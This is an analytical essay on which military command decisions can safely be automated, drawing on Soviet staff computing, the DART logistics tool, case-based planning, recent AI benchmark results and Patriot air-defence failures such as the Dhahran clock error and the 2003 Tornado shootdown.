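# Which military command decisions can safely be automated

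## What commanders decide and what computers do well and badly

A command decision is a choice by someone with authority over armed forces about what those forces should do, when, and within what limits. Examples include a general ordering a division to hold a river line and a lieutenant telling a mortar team to stop firing. Computers have played a part in such choices for decades; *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision support systems to the 1970s. For a few tasks, such as shooting down incoming missiles, armed forces can also let a computer's output take effect without anyone making a choice.

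Whether computers should make command decisions depends on their strengths and weaknesses. A computer follows its instructions exactly, even when they no longer make sense. It can do badly in cases nobody foresaw, and it sometimes malfunctions. But it keeps records without loss, and it can recognise a familiar situation in a fraction of the time a human staff needs. These traits matter much more for some military decisions than for others, so the answer for a fuel convoy may differ from the answer for an artillery strike.

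### One operation, from aim to fire

Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, point out that an order comes at the end of a long process in which the commander and staff gather and analyse information, organise resources, plan and coordinate. To see where decisions arise in this process, suppose a brigade (a few thousand soldiers) has to take a bridge so that a relief column can cross on Thursday morning.

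The headquarters above the brigade sets the aim and the limits. For example, the column must cross the river by Thursday, and no artillery may fall on the town on the far bank. If a flood washes away the bridge on Wednesday, the brigade can no longer follow an instruction to seize it, but the aim still stands, so a good brigade commander looks for a ford without waiting for a new order. Western armies encourage this habit and call it mission command. It descends from the German *Auftragstaktik*, and Simonetti and Tripodi give much of the credit to Helmuth von Moltke, a nineteenth-century Prussian general who preferred general directives to detailed orders.

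The brigade then assesses where the enemy is, whether the bridge will carry tanks, and how rain would affect the river. Reports conflict, and some are hours old. The assessment doesn't move any troops by itself, but the commander still decides what to treat as true and when to stop looking for more information.

The staff then drafts courses of action, which are worked-out ways of carrying out the mission, with forces, timing and routes. They might draft one plan to assault the bridge at dawn and another to cross upstream by boat at night. The commander picks one and allocates forces to it, choosing one battalion to lead and another to wait in reserve. Only one of the two can have the engineers, so the commander also decides which.

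The last decision is whether to fire. When a drone operator reports guns in an orchard, an officer has to decide whether they are guns, whether they are the enemy's, whether a strike would stay within the limits, and whether to shoot now. Unlike a convoy, which a commander can turn around, a shell can't be recalled once it is fired.

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) sorts the military uses that governments and companies have proposed for AI into three categories: situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction. The scheme is useful, but planning and execution is a very broad category. It includes both resupply planning, where a mistake usually delays supplies by hours, and the choice of artillery targets, where a mistake can kill civilians.

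### Automating a decision and supporting one

A decision is automated when the machine's output takes effect without a person choosing. If a person must accept the output first, the machine provides decision support. For example, software that ranks three routes for a fuel convoy and waits for the logistics officer to choose provides decision support, but it would automate the decision if it sent the new route straight to the drivers' screens.

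In practice the distinction is often unclear. Simonetti and Tripodi use the OODA loop, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's description of decision-making in four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. They expect automation to speed up every stage except deciding, which they think will still need a human "on the loop". That phrase usually means a supervisor who can step in but doesn't choose each action. By the definition above, much of what is called "on the loop" is therefore automation with a human veto. Faster machines also leave the supervisor less time to use that veto. Even a person who must approve each output may do so out of habit. Psychologists have measured this in experiments on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it.

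Simonetti and Tripodi also cite US Marine Corps doctrine, which holds that a military decision is "not merely a mathematical computation". This is plainly true of choosing the aim, but less obviously true of routing trucks, which is mostly computation once someone has fixed the destination and the priorities.

### Three weaknesses and two strengths

Rigidity means applying a fixed rule or goal even when the reason for it is gone. For example, a brigade's supply software might send fuel to any battalion whose stocks fall below 40 per cent. If one battalion has left its vehicles behind to cross by boat and its stocks are at zero, the software will keep sending fuel trucks, as programmed, even though the battalion has no vehicles to fill.

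Brittleness is a sharp drop in performance on cases unlike those a system was built or trained for. A program that learned to find tanks from summer photographs may miss most tanks under snow and camouflage netting.

A system is unreliable if it breaks down, or gives wrong or inconsistent answers, on cases it was designed to handle. For example, a program built to identify vehicles in clear summer pictures might label the same vehicle a tank in one frame and a tractor in the next. Ordinary testing measures unreliability fairly well, because testers can run the intended cases thousands of times. It is much worse at exposing brittleness, which is failure on cases nobody thought to include.

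Exact recall can also be a weakness, because a computer returns a stored record unchanged whether or not it is still true. If an engineer recorded in 2019 that a bridge carries 60 tonnes, the database still returns 60 tonnes today, even if a flood undercut one of the piers last spring.

Matching means recognising a new situation as one of a known kind and applying the response stored for that kind. For example, when a radar picks up an object whose path fits that of a mortar bomb, the software sounds an alarm where the bomb is about to land. No human lookout could work out the landing point in time, but the software sets off the wrong response just as quickly when the match is false.

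### How the trade-off differs by type of system

Wood and colleagues argue that people should stop criticising or defending "military AI" as a single thing, because an objection to one kind of system often doesn't hold for another. Three kinds matter most for command decisions.

A rule-based system follows conditions and responses that people wrote. Early decision support relied on decision trees, branching series of questions that ended in a recommendation. Such software is exact, and an inspector can check every branch, but it is also rigid. Much newer products still use rules. Palantir, the American data company, advertises that its MetaConstellation platform notifies operators when conditions they have set are met. If an officer asked for an alert when more than ten vehicles gathered near a bridge, nine vehicles carrying an assault bridge would not trigger it.

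A learned model is software whose behaviour developers fit to examples. It handles variation that would defeat a rule, such as a tank seen from an angle missing from its training pictures, but nobody can list in advance where it will go wrong. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on Houston might not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. They also note that models that had forecast shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Operators can sometimes, but not always, see such a decline as it happens.

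Many products combine a learned model with a database. The facial recognition company Clearview AI, which has offered its services to Ukraine, claims to hold two billion images from Russian social media. Its system retrieves stored records exactly but matches new photographs to them only approximately, so it can return an intact record of the wrong person. Wood and colleagues describe the system's overall reliability as unclear.

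Developers train a language model largely on text. It accepts almost any situation described in words, so it rarely stops because no rule matches. But it retains facts from training as statistical traces, and it can give a wrong load limit for a bridge as confidently as a right one. Developers therefore often connect the model to a database so that it can look up the figure. The model then gives the exact recorded limit if it fetches the right entry and copies it correctly, but that limit may be too high if water has undercut a pier since it was recorded.

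Probasco and colleagues see nothing inherently wrong with using language models for decision support, but they worry about systems whose scope is too broad. Some early demonstrations showed an all-purpose assistant that identified enemy units, analysed intelligence, generated courses of action and sent commands to uncrewed vehicles. Nobody can test such an assistant on everything a tired officer might ask, and its conversational style encourages a wide range of requests. Probasco and colleagues want these systems to have a defined set of tasks, with testing for each.

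### Fitts's list and Klein's fire commanders

The classic attempt to divide work between people and machines is a 1951 report on air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts for the US National Research Council. It credited people with detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, generalizing from particular cases, and exercising judgment. It credited machines with acting quickly, applying force smoothly and precisely, repeating routine tasks, reasoning deductively (including calculating), and doing many things at once.

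The list's treatment of memory now looks strange. Fitts and his colleagues judged machines better at storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, and people better at storing large amounts for a long time and recalling the relevant facts at the right moment. They were comparing people with the machines of their day, which had tiny memories. Cheap storage has since given computers the advantage in long-term storage. The human advantage in knowing which stored facts matter at the moment has held up better, as in the case of the 60-tonne bridge, where the useful thought is that somebody should go and look at the pier.

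Perceiving patterns was on the human side too, and research suggests that much of commanders' skill consists of it. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986), the psychologist Gary Klein, with Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco, interviewed experienced fire service commanders about difficult incidents. In about four-fifths of the decisions, the commanders recognised the fire as a familiar type and immediately thought of a suitable response, without weighing options against each other as textbooks describe. Klein named this recognition-primed decision-making, and he and other colleagues later found the same pattern among officers of US Navy air-defence cruisers.

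So matching does not separate computers from people, but what Klein's commanders did next may. Before acting, a commander would often imagine carrying out the response. If the commander foresaw a problem, such as stairs that would not hold the crew, he or she would change the plan or consider another. Recognizing a kind of fire also led the commander to expect certain behavior, and when the fire behaved differently, the commander reconsidered what kind of fire it was. A simple lookup from situation to response includes neither check unless someone adds it.

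This evidence is limited because the commanders were reconstructing their thoughts afterwards, and because fires are common and the results of decisions are visible within minutes. Daniel Kahneman and Klein, who had started from opposite views of intuition, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that it deserves trust only where the environment is regular and the person has had practice with feedback. Few officers have ever seized a defended bridge, so in rare decisions like this the human also lacks familiar experience to draw on.

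### Unfamiliar problems

Results from 2026 suggest it is no longer enough to say that machines fail on anything really new, and that people must therefore keep every decision that involves a surprise. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, introduced a set of small games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, and has to work out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. The score compares the number of actions the player needs with the number needed by people playing the same game for the first time. Human testers could solve every game, but in March 2026 the leading AI models scored below 1%.

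By the end of the year that gap had mostly closed. On the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). With an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between moves, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. ARC Prize had already found that September's GPT-6 Astra, with the adapter, used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

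A model's performance depends partly on the software around it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier model whose scores tripled, with no change to the model itself, once it retained its reasoning and condensed long histories. An army buying such a system therefore needs test results from the software setup it will use in the field. The leading models' scores are also a poor guide to how weaker models will perform. ARC Prize's *Results* puts Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, at 2.82%, and a computer in a command vehicle with no link to a data centre may have to run a model closer to that level.

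ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that the games are relevant to real tasks because both require handling novelty and ambiguity, planning and adapting. A model that cannot do these things in a simple game is a poor candidate for doing them in war. Success in the games would be much weaker evidence that a model could do them in war. The grid does not change until the player moves, the first level is an easy introduction, and some games have an undo button. Guards and patrols follow fixed rules, so they do not study the player or set traps. Most importantly, a player can experiment without serious harm, whereas a brigade that locates a minefield by trial and error loses soldiers. ARC Prize itself says that the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Even a model that is good at learning rules would face a further limit, which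 Probasco and colleagues point out: some uncertainty about an opponent's next move remains however much data one collects.

### What "safely" means

Automating a decision is safe if the expected harm is no greater than it would be with people deciding, and if people notice the errors in time to correct them. Automation doesn't have to be perfect, because human commanders make terrible mistakes too. Harm includes harm from delay, so when a mortar bomb is in the air, the slowness of human decisions is a disadvantage.

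Both conditions matter, as an example with invented figures shows. Let *p* be the chance of a wrong decision, *c* the share of wrong decisions that someone catches in time, and *h* the harm from one that nobody catches. Expected harm per decision is then *p* × (1 − *c*) × *h*. If software errs once in 100 fire requests and nobody catches the errors, its expected harm is 0.01*h* per request. If officers err three times in 100 but their colleagues catch four in five of those errors, the expected harm is 0.006*h*, which is lower than the software's even though the officers err more often. Sharing software between batteries adds to the danger, because a single fault can cause errors in all of them on the same night, while an officer's mistake is confined to that officer.

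*p* is often unknown. Probasco and colleagues cite research finding that few models of tactics or operations have been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. That is one reason others have looked for signs that are easier to observe. The engineer Mary Cummings proposes how uncertain a task is, while Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay use how good the data are and how hard the judgment is. The time available for correction is easier to estimate. If a convoy is sent on a wrong route, a driver has hours to radio back that the road is gone, but a wrong fire order can be corrected only before the gun fires.

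## Planning supply and troop movements

People often pick logistics as the first military task to automate, partly because a lost convoy can radio back. Goldfarb and Lindsay, for example, class it among the tasks where automation has an advantage. Much of the work is also arithmetic, such as calculating how many trucks it takes to move a given amount of fuel in a day. Soviet staffs began using computers for this arithmetic in the 1960s, and American planners used a computer tool for the Gulf deployment of 1990. Both used the computers in peacetime or far from the fighting.

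### The Soviet division of work

Abramov and Savelyev's *A System for the Collection, Processing, and Transmission of Information* (1978) explains how the Leningrad Military District chose its first computer tasks. It is a secret 1964 article from *Military Thought*, a journal of the Soviet defence ministry, that the CIA translated in the 1970s. The staff wanted to use a computer wherever it would be faster or more accurate than manual work. These tasks included tracking aviation fuel in depots, compiling figures on food supply, and calculating how many warheads the artillery needed for a year's training. For exercises, they also included march calculations, which give the time and road space that troops need to move.

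For everyday tasks such as fuel returns, which come in daily in the same form, the staff could draw a diagram of which garrison reported what, and to whom. They couldn't plan the reporting in advance for exercises, even though these were only rehearsals for war, because each one had a different concept, different forces and a different layout of headquarters.

*The Use of Mathematical Methods by Staffs* (Tatarchenko 1976, first published in Russian in 1969) divided the work of preparing a decision into gathering information, which took 65 to 75 per cent of the effort, calculation, which took 20 to 25 per cent, and analysis and judgment, which took 5 to 15 per cent. Judgment, however, made up most of the commander's own share. The commander set the purpose of each calculation, the measure of success and the standard to reach. For a troop movement, the measure might be the time it took, the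 transport it used, or the losses from enemy strikes along the way. Officers then collected the data, the computer did the calculations, the staff checked the results, and the commander accepted or rejected them.

Tatarchenko called the idea that computers would one day make command decisions "fundamentally incorrect". But his procedure let the computer pick the plan that did best on the main measure while staying within limits on the others. If a commander asked for the fastest move with losses under 5 per cent, the computer would return that plan, and nobody might ever see the one that took a day longer and lost no one. So choosing the measure was already a large part of the decision. The subject attracted enough attention abroad that the US Air Force published a translation of a Soviet book on it, Druzhinin and Kontorov's *Decision making and automation* (1975).

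### The case against OPYT

In 1968 the Soviet Union was planning a purpose-built network to automate command from top to bottom, but it would be slow and expensive to build. As a short cut, P. Kurochkin, a general of communications troops, proposed putting an ordinary civilian computer, the Minsk-22, on vehicles at the headquarters of armies and fronts (groups of armies) and connecting it over existing lines. His model was OPYT, a system already running in the Leningrad district. Five colonels, including Kolgushkin and Chernyshev, replied to him in *Speeding Up the Automation of Control Processes in Ground Forces Formations* (1976).

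Kurochkin had reported that OPYT solved certain problems 3.1 times faster than people did by hand. Kolgushkin answered that this was no use for the most urgent work. To hit an enemy missile before it was launched, a staff needed data within two to five minutes, which meant sending and processing information 20 to 30 times faster.

Chernyshev pointed out that OPYT sped up the wrong part of the job, since officers would still collect reports, code them and punch them onto cards by hand. In a mathematical model of the whole control cycle, automating the calculations alone shortened the cycle by only 16 per cent. Tatarchenko's figures help explain why the saving was so small. If calculation takes up a share *f* of the work and a computer does it *s* times faster, the saving on the whole job is *f* × (1 − 1/*s*). Tatarchenko put *f* at 20 to 25 per cent and *s* at 3.1, which gives a saving of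 14 to 17 per cent. Even an infinitely fast computer could not have saved more than a quarter of the effort. The close match between the two results may be partly luck, since Tatarchenko measured effort and Chernyshev measured elapsed time.

Malenko objected that transmission errors were too frequent for an automated system. Wire lines garbled about one character in 1,000 and radio at least one in 100, while an automated system could tolerate only one in 10,000 to 100,000. Chernyshev estimated that the reports on nuclear strikes reaching a division came to about 1,200 words. At six characters a word, radio would introduce about 72 errors. An officer reading an ordinary sentence can usually guess the right letter, but OPYT's coded messages had no redundancy, so a wrong digit looked just like a right one. The operators could read each message back or send it three times, but either would slow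 down a system meant to save time.

Sagaydak added that peacetime problems reached the computer on a schedule and were largely unrelated, so the Minsk-22 could solve them one at a time. In combat, a headquarters would need to solve many linked problems at once and could not spare officers to translate reports into machine language.

None of this counted much against using the computer in peacetime, which the colonels mostly supported. Khabarov gave the best example. Thirty officers in a military district needed two to two and a half months to produce one plan for allocating personnel for mobilisation. He expected a computer to produce one in eight to ten hours and amend it in one or two. The staff could then compare several plans instead of accepting the only one they had time to write. These were forecasts, but the case is persuasive because a mobilisation plan sits in a safe for months,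 which gives officers time to find its mistakes.

The critics' preferred alternative took far longer than they hoped. *The Russian Military Decision-Making Process & Automated Command and Control* (McDermott and Bartles, 2020) describes Russian military decision-making as largely paper-based until the reforms that began in 2008.

### DART and the Gulf deployment

The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) grew out of a research programme of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, also known as DARPA). It helped planners work out whether the United States had the ships, aircraft and ports to move a force overseas by a given date. Berliner, Thacker and McCormack (1992) describe how it worked in *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description*. They came from three organisations involved in the project, including the contractor Bolt Beranek and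 Newman (BBN).

The planner started with a deployment database, which lists every unit and load to be moved, with its planned journey. The planner entered into DART which ships and aircraft were available and how much each port could handle. A simulation then modelled the loads moving through the ports and produced graphs of what would arrive when, and which ports would be overloaded. Suppose a plan schedules 60,000 tonnes to arrive over ten days at a port that can unload 4,000 tonnes a day. The port needs 15 days, so the last cargo is unloaded five days late. The planner might then send some of the cargo to a second port and run the simulation again.

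The planner always decided what to change and when the plan was good enough, so DART was a decision-support tool. Its main benefit was speed. Berliner and colleagues wrote that with the older systems, creating or changing a deployment database often took longer than the crisis it was for.

According to BBN's *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997), DART's developers demonstrated it on 25 July and 3 August 1990, and Iraq invaded Kuwait between the two demonstrations. They installed it in mid-August at US Transportation Command, which runs military transport, and soon redirected the project to support the build-up in Saudi Arabia.

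The claims about what DART achieved vary in quality. Berliner and colleagues say that the time between running a simulation and acting on its results fell from days to minutes. BBN says DART was "credited with reducing routine plan analysis from 3 days to 1 day", without saying who gave the credit. The two figures are compatible because the simulation was only one part of the analysis and people still did the rest, which is also why OPYT saved so little. Both figures come from the developers, but a threefold gain is believable given how slow the old systems were.

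The most famous claim has much weaker support. The US Department of Commerce's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (1994) said that DART alone "reportedly" more than offset everything ARPA had spent on AI research in 30 years. Supporting this would require an estimate of what the deployment would have cost without DART, and the claim comes with none. Tate's *Smart Planning* (1996) repeated the claim, citing the Commerce report, but dropped "reportedly" and widened ARPA's spending to all US government investment in AI research. In BBN's own, more modest account, DART assisted with planning for "portions of this operation".

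All these claims are about time or money. To decide whether DART's plans could safely have gone into effect without a planner, one would want to know how often units arrived on the day the simulation predicted.

The Commerce assessment also describes a more limited program, the Automated Airload Planning System, which works out where to put cargo so that an aircraft stays balanced. It cut the job from about a week to about an hour. Load planning is a better candidate for full automation than deployment planning because the rules of balance don't change from one war to the next. The program's errors would typically come from wrong weights in the records, which a crew can catch by weighing the cargo.

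### Reusing old plans

To save time, Tatarchenko also suggested that staffs do their calculations in advance for the most likely situations and put them on index cards. When a task came in, an officer would pull out the card for the most similar situation and adjust the figures. Computer scientists later developed a similar method called case-based planning. It is a form of matching in which the stored response is only a starting point.

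In the 1990s BBN built a tool of this kind called ForMAT, the Force Management and Analysis Tool. Planners used it to store plans for deploying forces, find old plans for tasks similar to a new one, and revise them.

A headquarters has stored the plans for three past deployments in a program that indexes them by force size, climate, and whether the force arrived by sea or air. The first deployment moved 2,800 troops by sea to a hot country, the second 3,000 troops by air to a cold one, and the third 900 troops by sea to a hot one. The new task is to send 3,000 troops by sea to a hot country. If the program counts anything within 10 per cent as the same size, it retrieves the first plan, which matches on all three features, while the third matches on two and the second on one.

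The program then adapts the old plan, which allowed 15 litres of water per soldier per day, or 42,000 litres. It scales this up to 45,000 litres and increases the food, tents and vehicles in the same proportion. Finally, it checks the result with a transport simulation, which shows that there are enough ships to deliver everything on time.

The program has worked well so far, searching every stored plan and immediately finding the right one. In the old deployment, though, the troops drank from the port city's mains, so the plan included pipes and tanks but no purification equipment. In the new city the mains are contaminated. Scaling the old list by 3,000/2,800 still gives no purifiers, because the old list had none. The transport check doesn't catch the mistake either, since leaving out heavy equipment makes the plan easier to ship and therefore look slightly better.

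A planner who knew why the old list had no purifiers would see the problem at once, and some researchers tried to keep that kind of knowledge with the plan. BBN describes a related program, the Force Module Expanded Requirements Generator, which retrieved ready-made groups of forces from a library and let the planner edit them. Rules then added the support units and supplies the force would need, and the program kept the justification for each support unit. Those justifications make it easier to see that a unit is no longer needed. They help less with a unit that was never on the list, unless somebody also recorded why it was left out.

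Timing also causes problems. Suppose the planner notices the missing purifiers and adds them at the end of the list, so they go on the last ship and arrive on day 16. If the first troops land on day 6, they spend ten days without clean water. BBN reports an experiment that added time constraints to case-based force selection, so that units would be available when needed. ForMAT's developers listed tracking such time relationships and suggesting revisions to the user as future work. The early tool was therefore mainly a very good system for storing and finding plans, and the planner did the difficult work of adapting them. A later system, JADE, combined ForMAT with a program that could generate plans as well as reuse them. Its developers said a planner could use it to build a preliminary deployment plan in under an hour.

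### Planning software today

Current American software still does much the same job as DART, in more detail. RTX, the defence company that now owns BBN, lists two BBN planning programs as US Transportation Command programs of record (established acquisition programmes). It says they develop, analyse and refine large numbers of plans within minutes or hours. Argonne, a US national laboratory, describes its work for the same command on the Analysis of Mobility Platform, which simulates movement by sea, air, road, rail and pipeline, tests whether operational plans are feasible, and looks for shortages of transport. The platform also sets out the pros and cons of different courses of action for decision makers, who still make the choice.

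RTX's figure is a vendor's claim about speed. As with the claims for DART, a plan produced quickly can still be wrong, and only a comparison of forecast with actual deliveries would show how often that happens. Data quality matters just as much. Air University's *Application of AI for Global Transportation Planning*, a list of research questions for American officers, asks how AI could use the large stores of transport data in the military's legacy systems. The same page cites DART as a past success, so DART is still a standard example of AI in military transport more than 30 years later.

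### Attacked roads and wrong stock figures

Logistics plans depend on enemy action as well as on distances, weights and quantities, and the usual case for automating them leaves enemy action out. Tatarchenko, a Soviet officer, warned that a staff could not calculate how long a troop movement would take until it had estimated the effect of enemy strikes on the roads and railways. *Fundamentals of Tactical Command and Control*, a 1977 Soviet textbook by Ivanov, Savel'yev and Shemanskiy, made the more basic point that a commander cannot give the enemy orders or demand reports from him. A planner can get fuel figures from a depot but has to estimate which bridges the enemy intends to bomb.

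Simulation can help with this, but a planner has to think of the attack first and guess how bad it would be. DART let planners change a port's capacity, so they could test what would happen if missiles destroyed half the berths. In the earlier example, the port would then unload 2,000 tonnes a day and need 30 days for the cargo, three times as long as the plan allows. A planner who saw this might arrange a second port in advance.

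An enemy can also exploit a program that always picks the most efficient route. Suppose a convoy can take a short road or a long one, and the enemy can ambush only one of them each night. An ambush destroys ten trucks, and the extra time and wear of the long road are as bad as losing two. Software that minimises distance sends the convoy down the short road every night, and once the enemy notices, the convoy loses ten trucks a night. Choosing at random with equal odds reduces the expected loss to the equivalent of six trucks, whichever road the enemy watches. A computer can easily choose at random, but the right odds depend on how much damage an ambush would do and how many the enemy can mount, and the enemy has every reason to hide this information.

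Wrong stock figures are a more ordinary danger. Abramov and Savelyev warned in 1964 that garbled input would cause stoppages and delays, and that undetected errors would be worse. Berliner and colleagues expected DART to increase the demand for accurate data because planners could now see it so easily. Better communications have dealt with most of Malenko's garbled characters, but they can't correct a figure that was wrong when a clerk typed it in.

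Suppose a depot's records show 400,000 litres of fuel, but a convoy took 150,000 this morning and nobody logged it. Software allocates 50,000 litres to each of eight battalions, and the sixth to arrive finds the tanks empty. Stock errors rarely stay hidden for long, because somebody finds the empty tanks. Whether that happens in time depends on how much fuel the battalions still have and how far away the next depot is. In an exercise the mistake wastes an evening, but during an advance it can leave three battalions stranded within range of enemy guns.

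This is a reason to automate routine resupply under conditions that a staff can check. The software could send fuel without approval as long as people regularly measure what is in the tanks, each unit keeps enough in reserve to survive a missed delivery, and the roads are out of the enemy's reach. If the enemy can hit the roads, the software should work out the options and an officer should choose the route and timing. An officer should also decide who gets fuel when there isn't enough for everyone, because choosing which battalions go without is a decision about how to fight the battle and depends on things that aren't in the stock records.

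## Firing at aircraft and missiles

An air-defence crew may have about a minute to decide whether a symbol on a screen is a missile, so armed forces gave computers a large part in this decision early on. The computers have helped to stop missiles, but one missed a missile because of an arithmetic error, and others have led crews to fire on their own side. Official investigators have examined the worst cases in unusual detail.

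### Why armed forces automated air defence early

Speed was the main reason for automating the decision to fire at aircraft and missiles. The Scud ballistic missiles that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War flew at about 100 kilometres a minute. Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles, which threatened shipping in the Strait of Hormuz in the 1980s, had flight times of seconds. When several missiles arrive together, a crew may not have time to consider each one.

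The work also suits a computer. A radar repeatedly measures an object's position, and software calculates its height, speed and direction from these measurements. Missiles of the same type fly in similar ways, so the software can match a track to a stored pattern. The battery's response, launching an interceptor, hardly varies either.

Radar is much worse at showing whose aircraft it has detected. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty warned that naval weapons could reach targets too far away for sensors to evaluate, and could often react before sensors had evaluated a target. Armed forces try to reduce this problem with identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radio sends a coded question and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. A correct reply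 is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because its equipment may have failed or may be using a different code from the radio.

### How Patriot selects a target

The US Army designed its Patriot missile system to shoot down Soviet aircraft over Europe, and later adapted it to stop short-range ballistic missiles. A battery has one radar, a control station and eight launchers. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the operators set which kinds of object the software will intercept. In 1991 they set it to intercept ballistic missiles.

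When the radar detects something with the characteristics of a Scud, the computer predicts where a Scud would be a moment later. It then processes radar returns only from that part of the sky, known as the range gate. If the object appears there, the computer treats it as a Scud and continues to track it.

Patriot also looks for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions and so threaten the battery. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of a British inquiry, explains that the software recognises hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply.

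In semi-automatic mode, the software recommends a target and an operator must order the launch, so the software provides decision support. In automatic mode, the system fires at a track that meets its criteria unless an operator blocks it, so the decision is automated with a human veto. In both modes, people choose beforehand which threats the software should look for.

Warships have similar settings. On the day the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988, one of its close-in guns was in automatic air-defence mode with "hold fire" switched on, so it could not shoot until someone switched that setting off.

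### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, a Scud hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery that protected the nearby air base did not fire at it. GAO traced the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

The computer counted tenths of a second from the moment it was switched on and stored the count as a whole number. To predict a Scud's position, it had to convert this count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. Dividing GAO's figure for the total error by the number of tenths shows that each tenth came out about 0.000000095 seconds too short. After 100 hours the computer had counted 3.6 million of them:

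3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO calculated that this moved the range gate 687 metres away from where the Scud would be. The shift was 7 metres after one hour, 55 metres after eight and 137 metres after 20. Israeli crews had measured the eight-hour shift as 20 per cent of the gate, which implies that the gate was about 275 metres deep. The Patriot would lose a Scud once the shift reached half that depth, after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and the shift was two and a half times the gate's depth.

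The army had most of this information two weeks earlier. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders chose not to attach portable ones because they feared that a recorder might shut the system down. The Israelis did attach them, and the Patriot project office in Alabama received their data on 11 February. A gate that moves 20 per cent in eight hours moves 50 per cent in 20 hours, so army officials could have worked out the limit by simple proportion. They did not, because they assumed that other crews ran their batteries for less than eight hours at a time.

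They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they also warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long was too long. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, a restart, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock to zero. Three restarts a day would have taken the battery offline for less than five minutes a day.

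The Patriot failure was mainly a case of unreliability, because by February 1991 the army was using its Patriots in the Gulf to stop Scuds. It was also partly a case of brittleness, since the designers had expected a battery to operate for only a few hours before it moved. Requiring an officer to approve each launch would not have helped, because the computer had lost track of the Scud and there was no target to approve.

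### A Tornado that matched the wrong pattern

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Late on 22 March, a British Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait had just begun its descent at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming directly towards them. They sent an IFF challenge, got no answer and fired in self-defence. Their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

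According to the Ministry of Defence, the Tornado fitted the stored pattern because the pattern was very broad, covering the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available around the world. An aircraft descending towards a base could also fall within it. The British board of inquiry thought that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The software could match a flight path to the pattern, but it could not account for the possibility that a friendly aircraft returning to land might follow the same path.

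The crew could see little more than the symbol and the lack of an IFF reply. The software already used the missing reply as one of its criteria, so it was not an independent check. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that with a wider view of the air traffic, the crew would probably have recognised the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF set.

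The crew had about a minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising threats in general, but had trained little on Iraq's own weapons or on spotting false alarms. The board concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Tornado's crew had no reason to think their IFF had failed. The ground crew had tested it before the flight, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. But the set had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and some faults of this kind did not trigger a cockpit warning. There were procedures for flying without IFF, but the crew could follow them only if they knew it had failed.

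American investigators put more weight on the aircraft's equipment. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story, reports US Central Command's finding that the IFF failure caused the misidentification and that the Patriot crew followed the rules of engagement. The British board agreed on both points but also blamed the rules, the criteria, the training and the planning of air routes. The board's view is more useful for deciding what to automate, because IFF sets will fail again and a crew following rules like these could then shoot down another friendly aircraft.

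### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Early in April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Nathan White, as he returned to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* (The Register, 2004). This time the software had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In another incident, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, a Patriot mistakenly tracked a US fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

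The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and found that it had done very well in its main role, defending against ballistic missiles. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board counted eight of these engagements as successes because other sensors had observed them well enough to confirm the result, and it judged the ninth a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

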